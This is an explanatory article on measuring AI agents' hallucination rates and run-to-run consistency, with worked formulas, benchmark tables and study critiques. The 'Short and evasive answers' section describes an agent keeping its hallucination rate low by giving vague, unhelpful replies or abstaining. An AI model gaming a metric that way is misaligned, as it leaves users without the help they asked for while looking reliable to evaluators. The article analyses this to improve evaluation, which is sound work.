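This method doesn't work for code. An answer may define a function itself and then call it, and a checker that searched the web for that one call would wrongly conclude that the function doesn't exist. So the judge reads the whole answer and looks for three things: installing a package that doesn't exist, importing something that doesn't exist, and calling a function that doesn't exist or giving it an invented argument. One of these is enough to mark the answer, and the rate by response is

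H = responses with at least one hallucination / all responses

In the test covered by The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*, the judge checked whether the cited source supported each claim. A true claim with a bad citation therefore fails, and a false claim passes if the source contains the same mistake. This means the article isn't quite right to say that even the best system produced incorrect information in nearly a third of cases. Invented claims without citations aren't counted. If the flight agent told its customer that changes are free two days ahead and cited nothing, this extractor would skip the sentence.

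### Why the checker needs the full text

Earlier evaluators mostly relied on SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, which Wei and colleagues published in 2024 with a set of questions that call for long answers. SAFE also splits an answer into single claims. For each claim, a model runs five rounds of searches, basing each new query on the earlier results, and then decides whether the results support the claim.

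The model gets only the title and few lines of text that a search engine shows on its results page. That is usually enough to check a well-known fact in an encyclopedia, but often too little for a detail in the middle of a paper. SAFE may then mark a true claim as unsupported, or accept a false one because a vague snippet seems to support it. Fan and colleagues describe a claim that certain hypothetical particles contribute to a rare decay. SAFE rejected it because the snippets showed only that the cited review was about those particles. Their own judge read the review and found the supporting passage.

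SAFE also needs no citations, so it can check uncited claims, which the newer method leaves out. But it checks them against whatever its search returns. An evaluator would prefer SAFE for finding out whether an agent's claims are true, but needs the newer method to find out whether the agent's citations can be trusted.

Checking claims by hand is hardly practical at this scale. Two postgraduates needed about ten hours to check ten answers, because they had to understand the cited papers first. The automatic extractor found 128 claims in the same ten answers, or about 13 per answer, so a sample of five covers only about 40% of the claims in a typical answer.

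### Real sources that do not support the claim

The models in the published results date from August to December 2025, so the figures are out of date. The table gives hallucination rates in percent for some of these models. "Search" means the model could search the web while it answered.

| Model | Average | Code | Legal | Medical | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, search | 30.2 | 29.0 | 33.0 | 29.2 | 29.6 |
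| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0 | 25.7 | 44.8 | 85.6 | 84.0 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking, search | 38.2 | 15.8 | 35.6 | 48.8 | 52.6 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 53.8 | 32.2 | 33.5 | 74.0 | 75.3 |
| GPT-5-nano | 85.1 | 71.0 | 77.3 | 95.3 | 96.9 |

Search cut the average for Claude Opus 4.5 from 60.0% to 30.2%, the lowest in the test. With search, Opus did slightly worse on code and GPT-5.2-thinking did slightly worse on law, but both differences are small enough to be chance.

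The average combines two different units. For Opus with search, the 29.6% for research questions is a share of claims, while the 29.0% for code is a share of whole answers. If claims fail independently at 29.6%, an answer with five claims has about an 83% chance of containing at least one failure. If a coding answer contains ten things that could be invented, and 29% of answers contain at least one invention, the rate per item is only about 3.4%, and the model would be far more reliable on code than the 29.0% makes it appear.

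The two verdicts are more informative than the total. On research questions, GPT-5.2-thinking with search failed the first test (does the source exist as cited?) on 6.4% of claims and the second (does it support the claim?) on 51.6%. A claim with a missing source normally fails both tests. Subtracting the first kind of failure from the total leaves the claims that cite a real source which doesn't support them:

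| Model, research questions | Source missing or miscited | Real source, no full support | All hallucinated claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28.1% | 47.2% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking, search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 52.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 29.6% |

For GPT-5.2-thinking, almost all of the improvement came from citing real papers more often. The share of claims that cited a real paper but went beyond its contents hardly changed. These errors are arguably worse for a reader, who may click the link, see that the paper exists and stop checking.

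This may be partly because the models could search the web but could not open PDF files, and many papers are available mainly as PDFs. Fan and colleagues also observed that Claude cited more encyclopedic sources and GPT more research papers. Encyclopedia pages are easier to open and to summarise correctly, so some of Claude's advantage in the second column may come from the kind of sources it cited.

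### Does the rate rise in later turns?

In the law, research and medical conversations, hallucination rates rose from one turn to the next. The researchers attribute this to the model seeing the whole conversation when it answers, including its own earlier mistakes, and building on them. To support this, they counted how many of the wrong references from the first turn reappeared later. The share ranged from 3.7% for DeepSeek-Reasoner (16 of 433) to 20.5% for GPT-5.2 without reasoning (34 of 166).

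So some mistakes carry over, but this is weak evidence that they cause the rise. The models never repeated most of their wrong references. DeepSeek-Reasoner repeated the smallest share of them and still had a higher overall rate on research questions than GPT-5.2 (88.6% against 79.4%). There is also no comparison with correct references, and a follow-up on the same topic is a good reason to cite the same paper again, whether or not the first citation was right. On the other hand, this count would miss cases where a model builds on an early false claim without repeating its citation.

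In coding conversations, by contrast, hallucination rates fell over the three turns. Fan and colleagues attribute this to the questions, which tend to start with building something and move on to fixing one function, leaving less room to make things up.

If narrower questions lower the rate for code, a change in the questions may also explain the rise elsewhere, which makes the first explanation harder to accept. The simulated user in the legal conversations had instructions to ask something specific about precedents, cases or principles, which is probably harder to answer than the broad opening question. Suppose that a model hallucinates in 40% of its claims on broad legal questions and 60% on specific ones, whatever the turn. If first turns are broad and third turns are specific, the rate rises from 40% to 60% even though the length of the conversation has no effect.

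An evaluator could separate the effect of the question from that of the earlier conversation by asking the third-turn question at the start of a new conversation, with just enough background to make sense. If the rate of made-up claims stays high, the question is the cause. A second check would keep the history but replace its false claims with true ones. *HALLUHARD* uses neither control. Its follow-up questions also depend on each model's answers, so by the third turn different models are answering different questions.

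Some evidence comes from a setting where the question did stay the same. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) passed a prompt through chains of two or three agents, each of which saw the original prompt and all the earlier answers and wrote an updated answer. The researchers scored every claim from 0 to 1 by how far it was from a set of verified facts, and combined this with an LLM judge's assessment. In the three-agent chains, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last.

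Seeing earlier mistakes therefore does not always lead to more of them. But revising an answer is easier than answering a new question, since the agent gets a second look at the same claims. Factual accuracy also fell from 0.789 to 0.769, so the later agents may have removed a few correct statements or made them vaguer, along with the false ones. The 0.272 score is not a share of false claims, so it can't be compared with the 30.2% above.

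### Three rates from the same answers

Abstentions cause more confusion than any other part of the count. Suppose a model gets 100 factual questions, answers 60 correctly and 10 wrongly, and says "I don't know" to the other 30. There are three reasonable ways to turn the 10 wrong answers into a rate:

wrong / all questions = 10 / 100 = 10%

wrong / answers given = 10 / (60 + 10) = 14.3%

wrong / questions not answered correctly = 10 / (10 + 30) = 25%

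The first measure is the chance that a question gets a false answer. The second is the chance that an answer the model gives is false, which matters most to someone reading it. The third is how often the model guesses when it doesn't know the answer.

The third is the hallucination rate in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a knowledge test by a company that compares AI models. The questions cover business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, models answer 3,000 questions without tools. The rate's denominator includes abstentions and partly correct answers, but partly correct answers don't count as hallucinations. The test also has a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

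The late-2026 results vary widely. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum reasoning effort. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort both have rates of 4%.

Astra's 59% is a share of the questions it did not get right, not of everything it says, so a model can have a high rate and still give few wrong answers. At maximum effort, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the best accuracy, 79%, and the best net score, 67, so it must have answered about 12% of all questions wrongly. Those wrong answers make up about 57% of the 21% of questions it did not get right, though this could be off by several points because the published figures are rounded.

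Three hypothetical models show how the rates can diverge. Model A is from the example above. Model B correctly answers 20 of the questions that Model A declined. Model C declines nearly every question.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of answers given | Wrong, of those not right | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 10 | 30 | 10% | 14.3% | 25% | 50 |
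| B | 80 | 10 | 10 | 10% | 11.1% | 50% | 70 |
| C | 5 | 1 | 94 | 1% | 16.7% | 1.1% | 4 |

B is better than A by any sensible standard, yet its rate on the last definition is twice as high. C looks almost perfect on that definition, although it is useless and the few answers it gives are the least reliable of the three. Real models like C exist. In the current version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* ranking, LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%. In an earlier version, the even smaller MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest, at 1%.

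A model with a low rate can still be knowledgeable, though. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) ranks Carbon, at high effort, first on AA-Omniscience as of late October. A new model can also have both a lower rate and higher accuracy than its predecessor. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 51%, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while accuracy rose by four points.

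That 51% can't be compared directly with the 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, because the question set changed in between. Version 1.1 dropped questions that most models could already answer, so the difference doesn't show that OpenAI's models got worse over the autumn.

OpenAI's figure for GPT-6 Astra was 4.2%, less than a tenth of the 51%. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, found that the company's launch page first gave 4.2%, then 2%, then 4.2% again within about a day. OpenAI told her that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points, but a change of that size is about half of a 4.2% rate. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy pointed out that the model's technical documentation doesn't give the number of test items. Without the items and the denominator, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the gap between 4.2% and 51% comes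 from easier questions and how much from a different way of counting.

None of these knowledge tests involves a conversation. They are useful for agents mainly as a hint of whether an agent will guess or admit that it has no answer when a tool returns nothing.

### From one claim to a whole conversation

A rate that sounds low for a claim can be very high for a conversation. If each claim has a probability p of being hallucinated, and claims fail independently, then

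chance of at least one hallucination in n claims = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 5% and n = 60, the chance of at least one made-up claim is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%, and the average conversation would contain three. The extractor found about 13 claims per answer to research questions, so a conversation at that rate reaches 60 claims in five turns. To have a 95% chance of making all 60 claims with none made up, the agent would need a rate below 0.09% per claim.

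Real claims are not independent. An agent that misreads one document may make six false statements about it, which concentrates the same 5% in fewer conversations. The 95% is therefore probably too high. An evaluator who has the complete conversations can count how many contain an error without using the formula.

Which of the two figures to report depends on how much harm a single error does. Someone collecting ideas for an essay can tolerate 5% of claims being wrong, but a lawyer filing a document in court can't. Some evaluators grade accordingly. In Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work that Artificial Analysis runs on 120 private tasks, a piece of work that meets every other criterion gets no credit if it contains one material hallucination. Limiting the rule to material hallucinations keeps a wrong page number from counting as much as an invented precedent.

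### Short and evasive answers

An agent can keep its hallucination rate low by saying very little. When the flight customer asks about fees, she needs to hear that the change costs $40, the fare difference is $60 and the total is $100. One agent tells her all three but adds the invented rule about free changes, which could cost her money later if she believes it. One of its four claims is made up, so its hallucination rate is 25%. Another agent replies only that fees may apply and that she can find details on the website, which doesn't help her at all. It has made no specific claims about her booking, so its rate is 0 divided by 0, which is undefined, and the evaluator has to decide whether to drop the answer or count it as perfect.

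Fan and colleagues address this problem by drawing five claims from every answer. This keeps a few very long answers from dominating the result and makes it easier to compare models that write at different lengths. It solves only part of the problem, because a model that sticks to the safest statements still gets a low error rate. Five claims drawn at random from twenty contain, on average, the same share of errors as all twenty. A model that makes only three claims in an answer, all correct, is also not penalized for the missing two.

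The number of claims collected is also useful because the hallucination rate alone doesn't show how much supported information a model gave. The evaluators could draw at most 1,500 claims per domain from 100 three-turn conversations. On the legal questions, GPT-5.2 produced 1,267 claims without reasoning and 1,477 at high reasoning effort, while its hallucination rate fell from 46.4% to 25.7%, so it evidently did not improve by saying less. For Claude Opus 4.5, the rate barely changed between low and high effort (46.2% and 44.8%), but the number of claims rose from 1,184 to 1,454 and the number of different sources from 734 to 1,073. Its high-effort answers therefore gave readers more supported information at about the same risk per claim.

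A more direct remedy is to measure coverage as well. For short questions, coverage is the share of questions that the model tries to answer: 70% for model A in the table above and 6% for model C. For longer answers, the evaluator lists the points that a good answer needs and counts how many the agent gets right:

coverage = required points stated correctly / required points

The first flight agent's coverage is 3 out of 3, and the second's is 0 out of 3. Writing the list takes work, and experts may disagree about what belongs on it for an open-ended research question. The list is fairly easy to write for a customer-service task, since the tool results and the written policy contain the answer.

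Combining accuracy and the hallucination rate into one number hides the problem again, because the choice of weights is subjective. The net score lets one right answer cancel one wrong answer, which is too lenient for medical doses and too harsh for film trivia. Artificial Analysis scores accuracy and the hallucination rate separately in its overall index and gives accuracy twice the weight. A model that declined every question would get full marks for its hallucination rate and none for accuracy.

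Whether a model abstains also depends on the question. Fan and colleagues asked several models 350 short questions. Some were about details of things that don't exist, such as the height of Mount Everbriar, and others were about details of real but obscure things, such as the dimensions of a painting in a small gallery or the identifier of a paper with six citations. The models often declined to answer when the artwork or paper was invented and tended to guess when it was real but obscure. The researchers suspect that a model has seen enough about an obscure painting to attempt an answer but not enough to get it right.

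If that is correct, tests built on invented names, like the nonexistent bookstore in *HalluLens*, will make models look more careful than they are, because users mostly ask agents about real things. The models also abstained far more on these short questions than in the long cited answers of the main test, so an agent that readily admits ignorance when asked for one fact may still invent details when asked for a report.

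## Does an agent do the same thing when the same task is repeated?

The flight agent rebooked the customer on one run and transferred her to a human on another, for a success rate of 50%. An agent that always helps this customer and always fails the next one has the same success rate, but its failures are predictable, so the airline's staff can learn which requests to handle themselves. Telling the two agents apart requires running each task more than once.

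### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Evaluators use two similarly named scores. For a given task, pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, describe pass@k as a test of whether an agent can succeed by retrying, and pass^k as a test of whether its success is reproducible.

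The usual way of estimating pass@k comes from a 2021 study of code generation by Chen and colleagues. A programmer can have a model write ten versions of a function, run the unit tests and keep one that passes, so one success is enough. Yao and colleagues pointed out that a customer service agent, by contrast, has only one chance with each customer, and a company may have millions of customers. They introduced pass^k for this kind of work in *τ-bench* in 2024.

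If an agent attempts a task n times and succeeds c times, the estimates are

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and is 0 if b is larger than a. The evaluator calculates these for each task and averages over the tasks.

If the agent succeeds in four of five runs, four of the ten possible sets of three runs contain only successes, so pass^3 is 0.4. Since only one run failed, every set of three contains at least one success, so pass@3 is 1.

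Raising the observed success rate to the power of k gives estimates that are too high on average. Here it gives 0.8³, or about 0.51, instead of 0.4. For example, an agent with a true success rate of 50% has a 25% chance of succeeding twice in a row. If an evaluator runs it twice and squares the observed rate, the result averages 37.5%. The counting formula is unbiased, so its result averages 25%.

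The same shortcut errs in the other direction, underestimating pass^2, when it is applied to an average over tasks. Milletarì and Kundu imagine an agent that succeeds 20% of the time on three quarters of its tasks and 80% of the time on the rest, for a mean of 35%. Squaring the mean gives 12%, but the true pass^2 is 0.75 × 0.2² + 0.25 × 0.8², or 19%. This is higher because many of the agent's successes come from tasks it usually completes, so they are more likely to repeat.

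In the first published results, on the retail tasks in *τ-bench*, GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of single runs, but its pass^8 (the chance of succeeding in all eight runs of a task) was below 25%. Its pass^8 would have been only 2% if it had had a 61% chance on every task, and 61% if it had always solved the same 61% of tasks. So GPT-4o could solve some tasks almost every time, but on many others its results varied between runs.

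Those results are from 2024, but later agents have shown a similar gap. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that operate a desktop computer. With GPT-5 as the model, a scaffold called Agent S3 solved about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten runs, but only about 36% in all ten, so it solved about 42% on some runs and not others. When only three runs were required to succeed, out of three, the score was 45%, so a pass^k figure is hard to interpret without the value of k.

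### Easy questions, asked again and again

The strongest models of late 2026 are much more consistent, at least on short and easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer in about a minute, such as how many of the mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Each model answered each question six times, without tools. The questions come in families of four close variants, and the main score is the chance that a model gets all 16 answers right when it answers each variant four times.

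The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try but averaged only 86% on the 16-answer score. The table shows why this drop is not quite the large loss of consistency it seems to be.

| Model | One try | At least one of four tries | All four tries | All 16 tries in a family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
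| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

GPT-6.2 Astra's first three figures are almost identical, so it nearly always gets the same result when a question is repeated. It got about 11 of the 544 questions wrong nearly every time. These seem to have been spread over about ten of the 136 families, which is enough to explain its 92.4%. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite often gets different results when a question is repeated. It answered 84% of the questions correctly at least once in four tries, but only 53% correctly all four times.

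Across all the models, Kelly and colleagues attribute roughly half of the shortfall on the 16-answer score to questions a model missed on all six runs, and the rest to questions it sometimes got right. The 86% therefore reflects both repeatable mistakes and run-to-run variation. The third column is a better measure of the variation alone, and the five best models score between 94% and 98% on it.

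More reasoning made the models more consistent. At its lowest reasoning setting, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.9% of the questions correctly at least once in four tries, but it answered only 90.7% correctly all four times, compared with 97.5% when it reasoned more. The extra reasoning hardly increased the share of questions it answered correctly at least once.

All these scores are probably lower than they would be on everyday easy questions, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had already got wrong. People got the original question in each family right 91% of the time without a calculator or search engine. They answered each question only once, so there is no human figure for consistency. The test also provides little direct evidence about agents, because an agent has to get many small things right in a row and use tools that may not respond the same way twice.

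### Scoring consistency separately from success

A low pass^k can mean that an agent is erratic or simply that it is bad at the task. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, wanted to measure the first without the second. Their outcome consistency score depends on how far the agent's success rate on each task is from 50%, the point at which its results are hardest to predict:

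C_out = (1 / T) × sum of (2p − 1)² over all T tasks

Here p is the share of a task's runs that succeeded. An agent that succeeds in four of five runs has a p of 0.8, so (2p − 1)² is 0.36. The table lists every possible result of five runs and how often each would occur for an agent with a 50% chance of success on each run.

| Successes in five runs | pass@3 | pass^3 | Outcome consistency | Chance for a coin-flip agent |
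|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3.1% |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 | 15.6% |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.04 | 31.3% |
| 3 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 31.3% |
| 4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.36 | 15.6% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3.1% |

An agent that always fails scores 1 for consistency, the same as one that always succeeds. Rabanser and colleagues chose this deliberately. They consider an agent that reliably solves 60% of tasks and reliably fails the rest much easier to manage than one with a 60% chance on every task, because users can find the first agent's weak spots and work around them. Over many runs, the first agent scores 1 and the second scores 0.04.

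Outcome consistency is only useful alongside the success rate, because a better agent can get a worse consistency score. If an agent's success rate on every task rises from 10% to 50%, its outcome consistency falls from 0.64 to 0. If the success rate then rises to 90%, outcome consistency returns to 0.64.

It also depends on the number of runs. The coin-flip agent ought to score 0, but five runs can't split evenly, so the lowest possible score on a task is 0.04. Weighting each score in the table by its chance gives an average of 0.2. More generally, for K runs and a true success rate of p, the average score is

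(2p − 1)² + 4p(1 − p) / K

A coin-flip agent would average 0.33 with three runs and 0.1 with ten, although its behaviour is the same. Scores from studies with different numbers of runs therefore aren't directly comparable. Results from the published paper also aren't comparable with those from an earlier draft, because other researchers found a mistake in the draft's calculation.

Comparing pairs of runs avoids the dependence on K, the number of runs. *Same Patient, Different Order* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared the medical orders that agents placed in this way, and the same method works for success and failure. If one of five runs fails, the outcomes differ in four of the ten possible pairs, so the disagreement is 0.4. An agent that succeeds or fails with equal chance has an average disagreement of 0.5, however many times it runs.

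### Comparing the steps between start and finish

Two successful runs can take different paths. In the original conversation, the flight agent made five tool calls: it looked up the booking, searched for flights, tried to change the booking but got an error, looked up the customer's profile, and then changed the booking. Suppose on another run it looks up the booking and the profile first, then searches for flights and makes the change without an error. The customer ends up on the same flight for the same price. Rabanser and colleagues compare such runs in three ways.

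One of their measures ignores the order of the actions and looks only at how often each type occurs. The evaluator works out what share of each run's actions belongs to each type, and then how far the two sets of shares are from their average. This distance is the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ × sum of P(a) log₂(P(a) / M(a)) + ½ × sum of Q(a) log₂(Q(a) / M(a))

P(a) and Q(a) are the shares of action type a in the two runs, and M(a) is their average. The divergence is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the runs have no action types in common. The score is 1 minus the average divergence over all pairs of runs. In the flight example, change requests make up two of five actions in one run and one of four in the other, and the other shares differ slightly. The divergence is 0.02, so the score is 0.98.

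To compare the order of the actions, the evaluator counts the fewest insertions, deletions and replacements that would turn one sequence into the other. This is called the edit distance. Dividing by the length of the longer sequence puts it on a scale from 0 to 1:

order similarity = 1 − edit distance / length of the longer sequence

Turning one flight run into the other takes three edits, and the longer run has five actions, so the similarity is 1 − 3/5, or 0.4. The two runs look quite different by this measure, although they look almost identical by the other.

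Resource use is the remaining measure. An agent that costs ten cents on one run and five dollars on the next is hard to budget for, even if both runs succeed. For each resource, such as money, time or the number of tool calls, the evaluator divides the standard deviation across runs by the mean, which gives the coefficient of variation (CV). The score is

C_res = exp(−average CV)

If five runs cost 10, 10, 10, 10 and 20 cents, the mean is 12 cents and the standard deviation is 4, so the coefficient of variation is 0.33 and the score is 0.72. An agent whose runs cost ten times as much would get the same score, because the score depends only on relative variation. Rabanser and colleagues include only successful runs in this score, since a failed run may be cheap because the agent stopped early.

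They average the two path scores into one, and then average that with outcome consistency and resource consistency to get an overall consistency score.

### Fifteen models over two years

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and May 2026. They range from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model attempted each task five times. The tasks were the 165 questions in the public part of GAIA and 26 airline tasks from *τ-bench* that had passed an earlier check for errors. GAIA tests general assistants on questions that involve web browsing, files and several steps of reasoning.

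Accuracy rose steadily over the period, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on *τ-bench* and hardly any on GAIA. Overall reliability here is the average of three scores, one for consistency and two that measure how well an agent copes with faults, changed data formats and reworded instructions, and whether its stated confidence matches its results. The small gains therefore do not by themselves show that consistency stood still. But the researchers also examined outcome consistency separately and found it low for all models, and even the newest did not reliably improve on both tests.

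The formula may explain some of this. If a model used to fail a task every time and now succeeds on half its runs, it has become more useful, but its outcome consistency on that task has dropped sharply. The same effect may also help explain why smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task. A simpler explanation is that weak models fail the same tasks every time. The researchers offer this explanation for some models that became more consistent on GAIA's harder questions.

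They also found that agents were much more consistent in the types of action they chose than in the order of those actions, a pattern they call "what but not when". They take this as a sign of unstable planning. But the order score for a pair of runs can never be higher than the frequency score, so the gap could not have gone the other way. Two runs with the same actions in the same order also have the same mix of actions, while runs with the same mix can have any order. The size of the gap could still be informative, but the two flight runs scored 0.98 for frequency and 0.4 for order without any serious failure of planning.

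Resource use varied widely, especially on GAIA, where agents have to deal with unpredictable web pages. For most models, the variation also grew as tasks became harder.

### Does a different path mean a worse result?

Many people would object that an agent's path doesn't matter as long as it completes the task. Looking up the profile before the flights does the customer no harm. Variety can even help. An agent that has several ways to do a task can switch if one fails, and a brainstorming agent would be of little use if it produced the same ideas every time.

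Rabanser and colleagues accept this. They reply that consistency is a property to measure, and that whether more of it is better depends on the job. Anyone who values flexibility can leave the path scores out of the average and use them only for diagnosis. In other settings, they think the path still matters, because an agent that works differently each time is harder to audit, and its changes are harder to review or undo.

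This is a reasonable defence of the measures, but it leaves the overall score hard to interpret, because an agent still loses points for harmless variety in the default version. Whether variety is harmless is partly an empirical question. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) examines this using six models from 2024 and 2025 and 19 office tasks, such as finding a contact and sending an email, or scheduling a meeting. Each model attempted each task ten times, making 1,140 runs in total. The tools always returned the same result for the same request, so any variation came from the models.

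Yagubyan calculated the similarity of the tool sequences from the edit distance, in the same way as Rabanser and colleagues. It averaged 0.87. To compare the arguments of the tool calls, he divided the number of name-value pairs that two calls share by the number of different pairs in either:

argument consistency = pairs in both calls / pairs in at least one call

Two calls that create a meeting with the same date and time but different titles share two of four distinct pairs and score 0.5. The average score was 0.69. The final messages to the user were identical in fewer than 5% of comparisons, so a test that requires matching text would reject nearly all of them.

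He then checked whether each run had used the necessary tools with suitable arguments and given a complete answer. When a model's ten runs of a task had a sequence similarity of at least 0.90, 90.2% of runs were correct, compared with 61.2% when the similarity was lower. Argument consistency had no significant relationship with correctness, and Yagubyan concludes that variation in arguments is harmless. For example, one run might search for "Alice" and another for "alice", and both would find her.

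The large difference between 90.2% and 61.2% doesn't show that taking a different path causes failure, because a hard or vague task can make an agent both less consistent and less accurate. The comparison is also between groups of ten runs, whereas Yagubyan recommends flagging any single run that departs from a reference sequence. To support this, he would need to show that the unusual runs within a group are the ones that fail.

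He also proposes checking only the first two tool calls, because 60% of the pairs that diverged did so within the first two steps. But even the hard tasks took only three tool calls on average, so the first two steps made up most of the run. Checking only the first two calls would miss the flight agent's important call, which is its last.

Variation in the arguments can matter a great deal in other kinds of work. Bellibatlu and colleagues had two small open models attempt 50 tasks, five times each, in a simulated medical records system where an agent can record measurements, order tests, request medication and refer patients to specialists. With Llama-3.1-8B at an ordinary level of randomness, at least one run placed an order in 43 of the tasks, and the orders differed between runs in all 43. In 26 tasks, some runs placed an order and others placed none. In 28, the code, value or dose differed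 between runs. The agent recorded one patient's blood pressure of 118/77 in three ways, including once with the upper value, 118, under the code for the lower one.

The benchmark's pass-or-fail verdict missed much of this variation. In 22 of the 43 tasks, the verdict was the same on all five runs even though the orders differed. Almost all of these were tasks that the agent failed every time, but in different ways. Bellibatlu and colleagues found no task in which an agent passed every run while ordering different things for the patient, so their results don't refute the idea that successful agents can vary harmlessly. The models were also small and weak, and the rates may be far lower for better ones.

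Still, the study shows a more useful way to compare paths. It separates the requests that change a record from those that only read it, and compares only the changes. The two flight runs are identical by that test, since both made the same change to the same booking. A run that charged a different card would count as different, even if it called the same tools in the same order.

### Why temperature zero does not remove the variation

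A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word, or piece of a word, and then picks one. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the model always picks the most probable option. Rabanser and colleagues found that results still varied when a task was repeated, even though they used temperature zero wherever the model allowed it.

Rounding is one reason an agent may act differently when the same task is repeated. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a long sum can depend slightly on the order of the additions. In standard computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) differ in the sixteenth decimal place. A company that serves a model to many people processes their requests in batches, and the size and contents of a batch can change the order of the calculations. This usually doesn't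 affect the output, but if two words are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and that choice affects every later word. An agent might then make a different tool call, get a different result and form a different plan.

Bellibatlu and colleagues sent the same medical questions to their two models at temperature zero, 20 times for each of twelve combinations of model, question and settings. All 20 answers were identical in every combination when the server handled one request at a time, but they varied in four of the twelve when other requests ran at the same time. Fixing the random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices, did not prevent this. There were at most three different answers among the 20, and in the example they describe, the answers recommended the same action in different words. However, small differences have more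 chances to grow in an agent's longer run.

Other variation comes from outside the model. In *τ-bench*, the agent ran at temperature 0 but the simulated user ran at temperature 1, so the user phrased requests differently each time. The benchmark's pass^k scores therefore measure both how consistent an agent is and how well it handles variation in the user's wording. That variation is realistic, but it means a lower score doesn't always reflect a less stable model.

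Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues removed as much of the model's randomness as they could by setting the temperature to zero and using software that gives the same result whatever else is in the batch. The table shows how this affected three small open models on desktop tasks.

| Model | Normal: pass^1 | Normal: pass^3 | Randomness removed: pass^1 | Randomness removed: pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
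| Qwen3-VL-8B | 32.9% | 22.2% | 29.3% | 16.6% |
| OpenCUA | 22.6% | 12.5% | 25.9% | 18.0% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 25.3% | 15.2% | 29.0% | 20.5% |

If both the model and the computer behaved identically every time, each task would either always succeed or always fail, and pass^1 and pass^3 would be equal. The two scores were still 8 to 13 percentage points apart. The remaining variation probably came mostly from the computer, since a window may open a moment later or a page may look slightly different. Removing the randomness also made Qwen3-VL-8B less reliable, so lowering the temperature doesn't always help.

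In another experiment, the researchers made cosmetic changes to the desktop between runs, none of which affected the task. Claude Sonnet 4.6's pass^3 fell from 61% to 56%. The drop for GPT-5 was smaller and could have been chance, and Kimi 2.5 was hardly affected.

Unclear instructions also cause variation, because an agent may choose a different reasonable interpretation on each run. When the researchers rewrote the tasks to spell out what the grader would check, GPT-5's pass^3 rose from 45% to 58%. But its pass^1 also rose, from 58% to 68%, so the gap between the two shrank by only a few points. The clearer instructions mainly helped GPT-5 succeed more often, and did much less to make its behavior consistent.

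## Does it matter how a task is worded or spread over turns?

Repeating a task with the same request leaves out much of how people talk to an agent. Customers word the same request differently, and they often remember a detail only later. The flight customer mentioned her 6 p.m. limit at the start, but another customer might give the same information in a different order, mentioning the limit only after the agent has offered her the 8:15 flight.

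### One instruction in five pieces

Laban and Hayashi (2025) tested this in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* by cutting complete instructions into pieces. In one instruction, a school maths problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model has to work out how long he needs to have 60. He gains 12 an hour, so the answer is 5 hours.

The model under test gets this problem in three ways. In the FULL condition, it gets the original text. In CONCAT, it gets a list of five short pieces in a single message. In SHARDED, a simulated user reveals at most one piece per turn, starting with the question of how long Jay will need. The other pieces are the fight with his sister, his speed, his target and the melting. Nobody tells the model that more information is coming. The conversation ends when the model gives the right answer or the user has revealed every piece.

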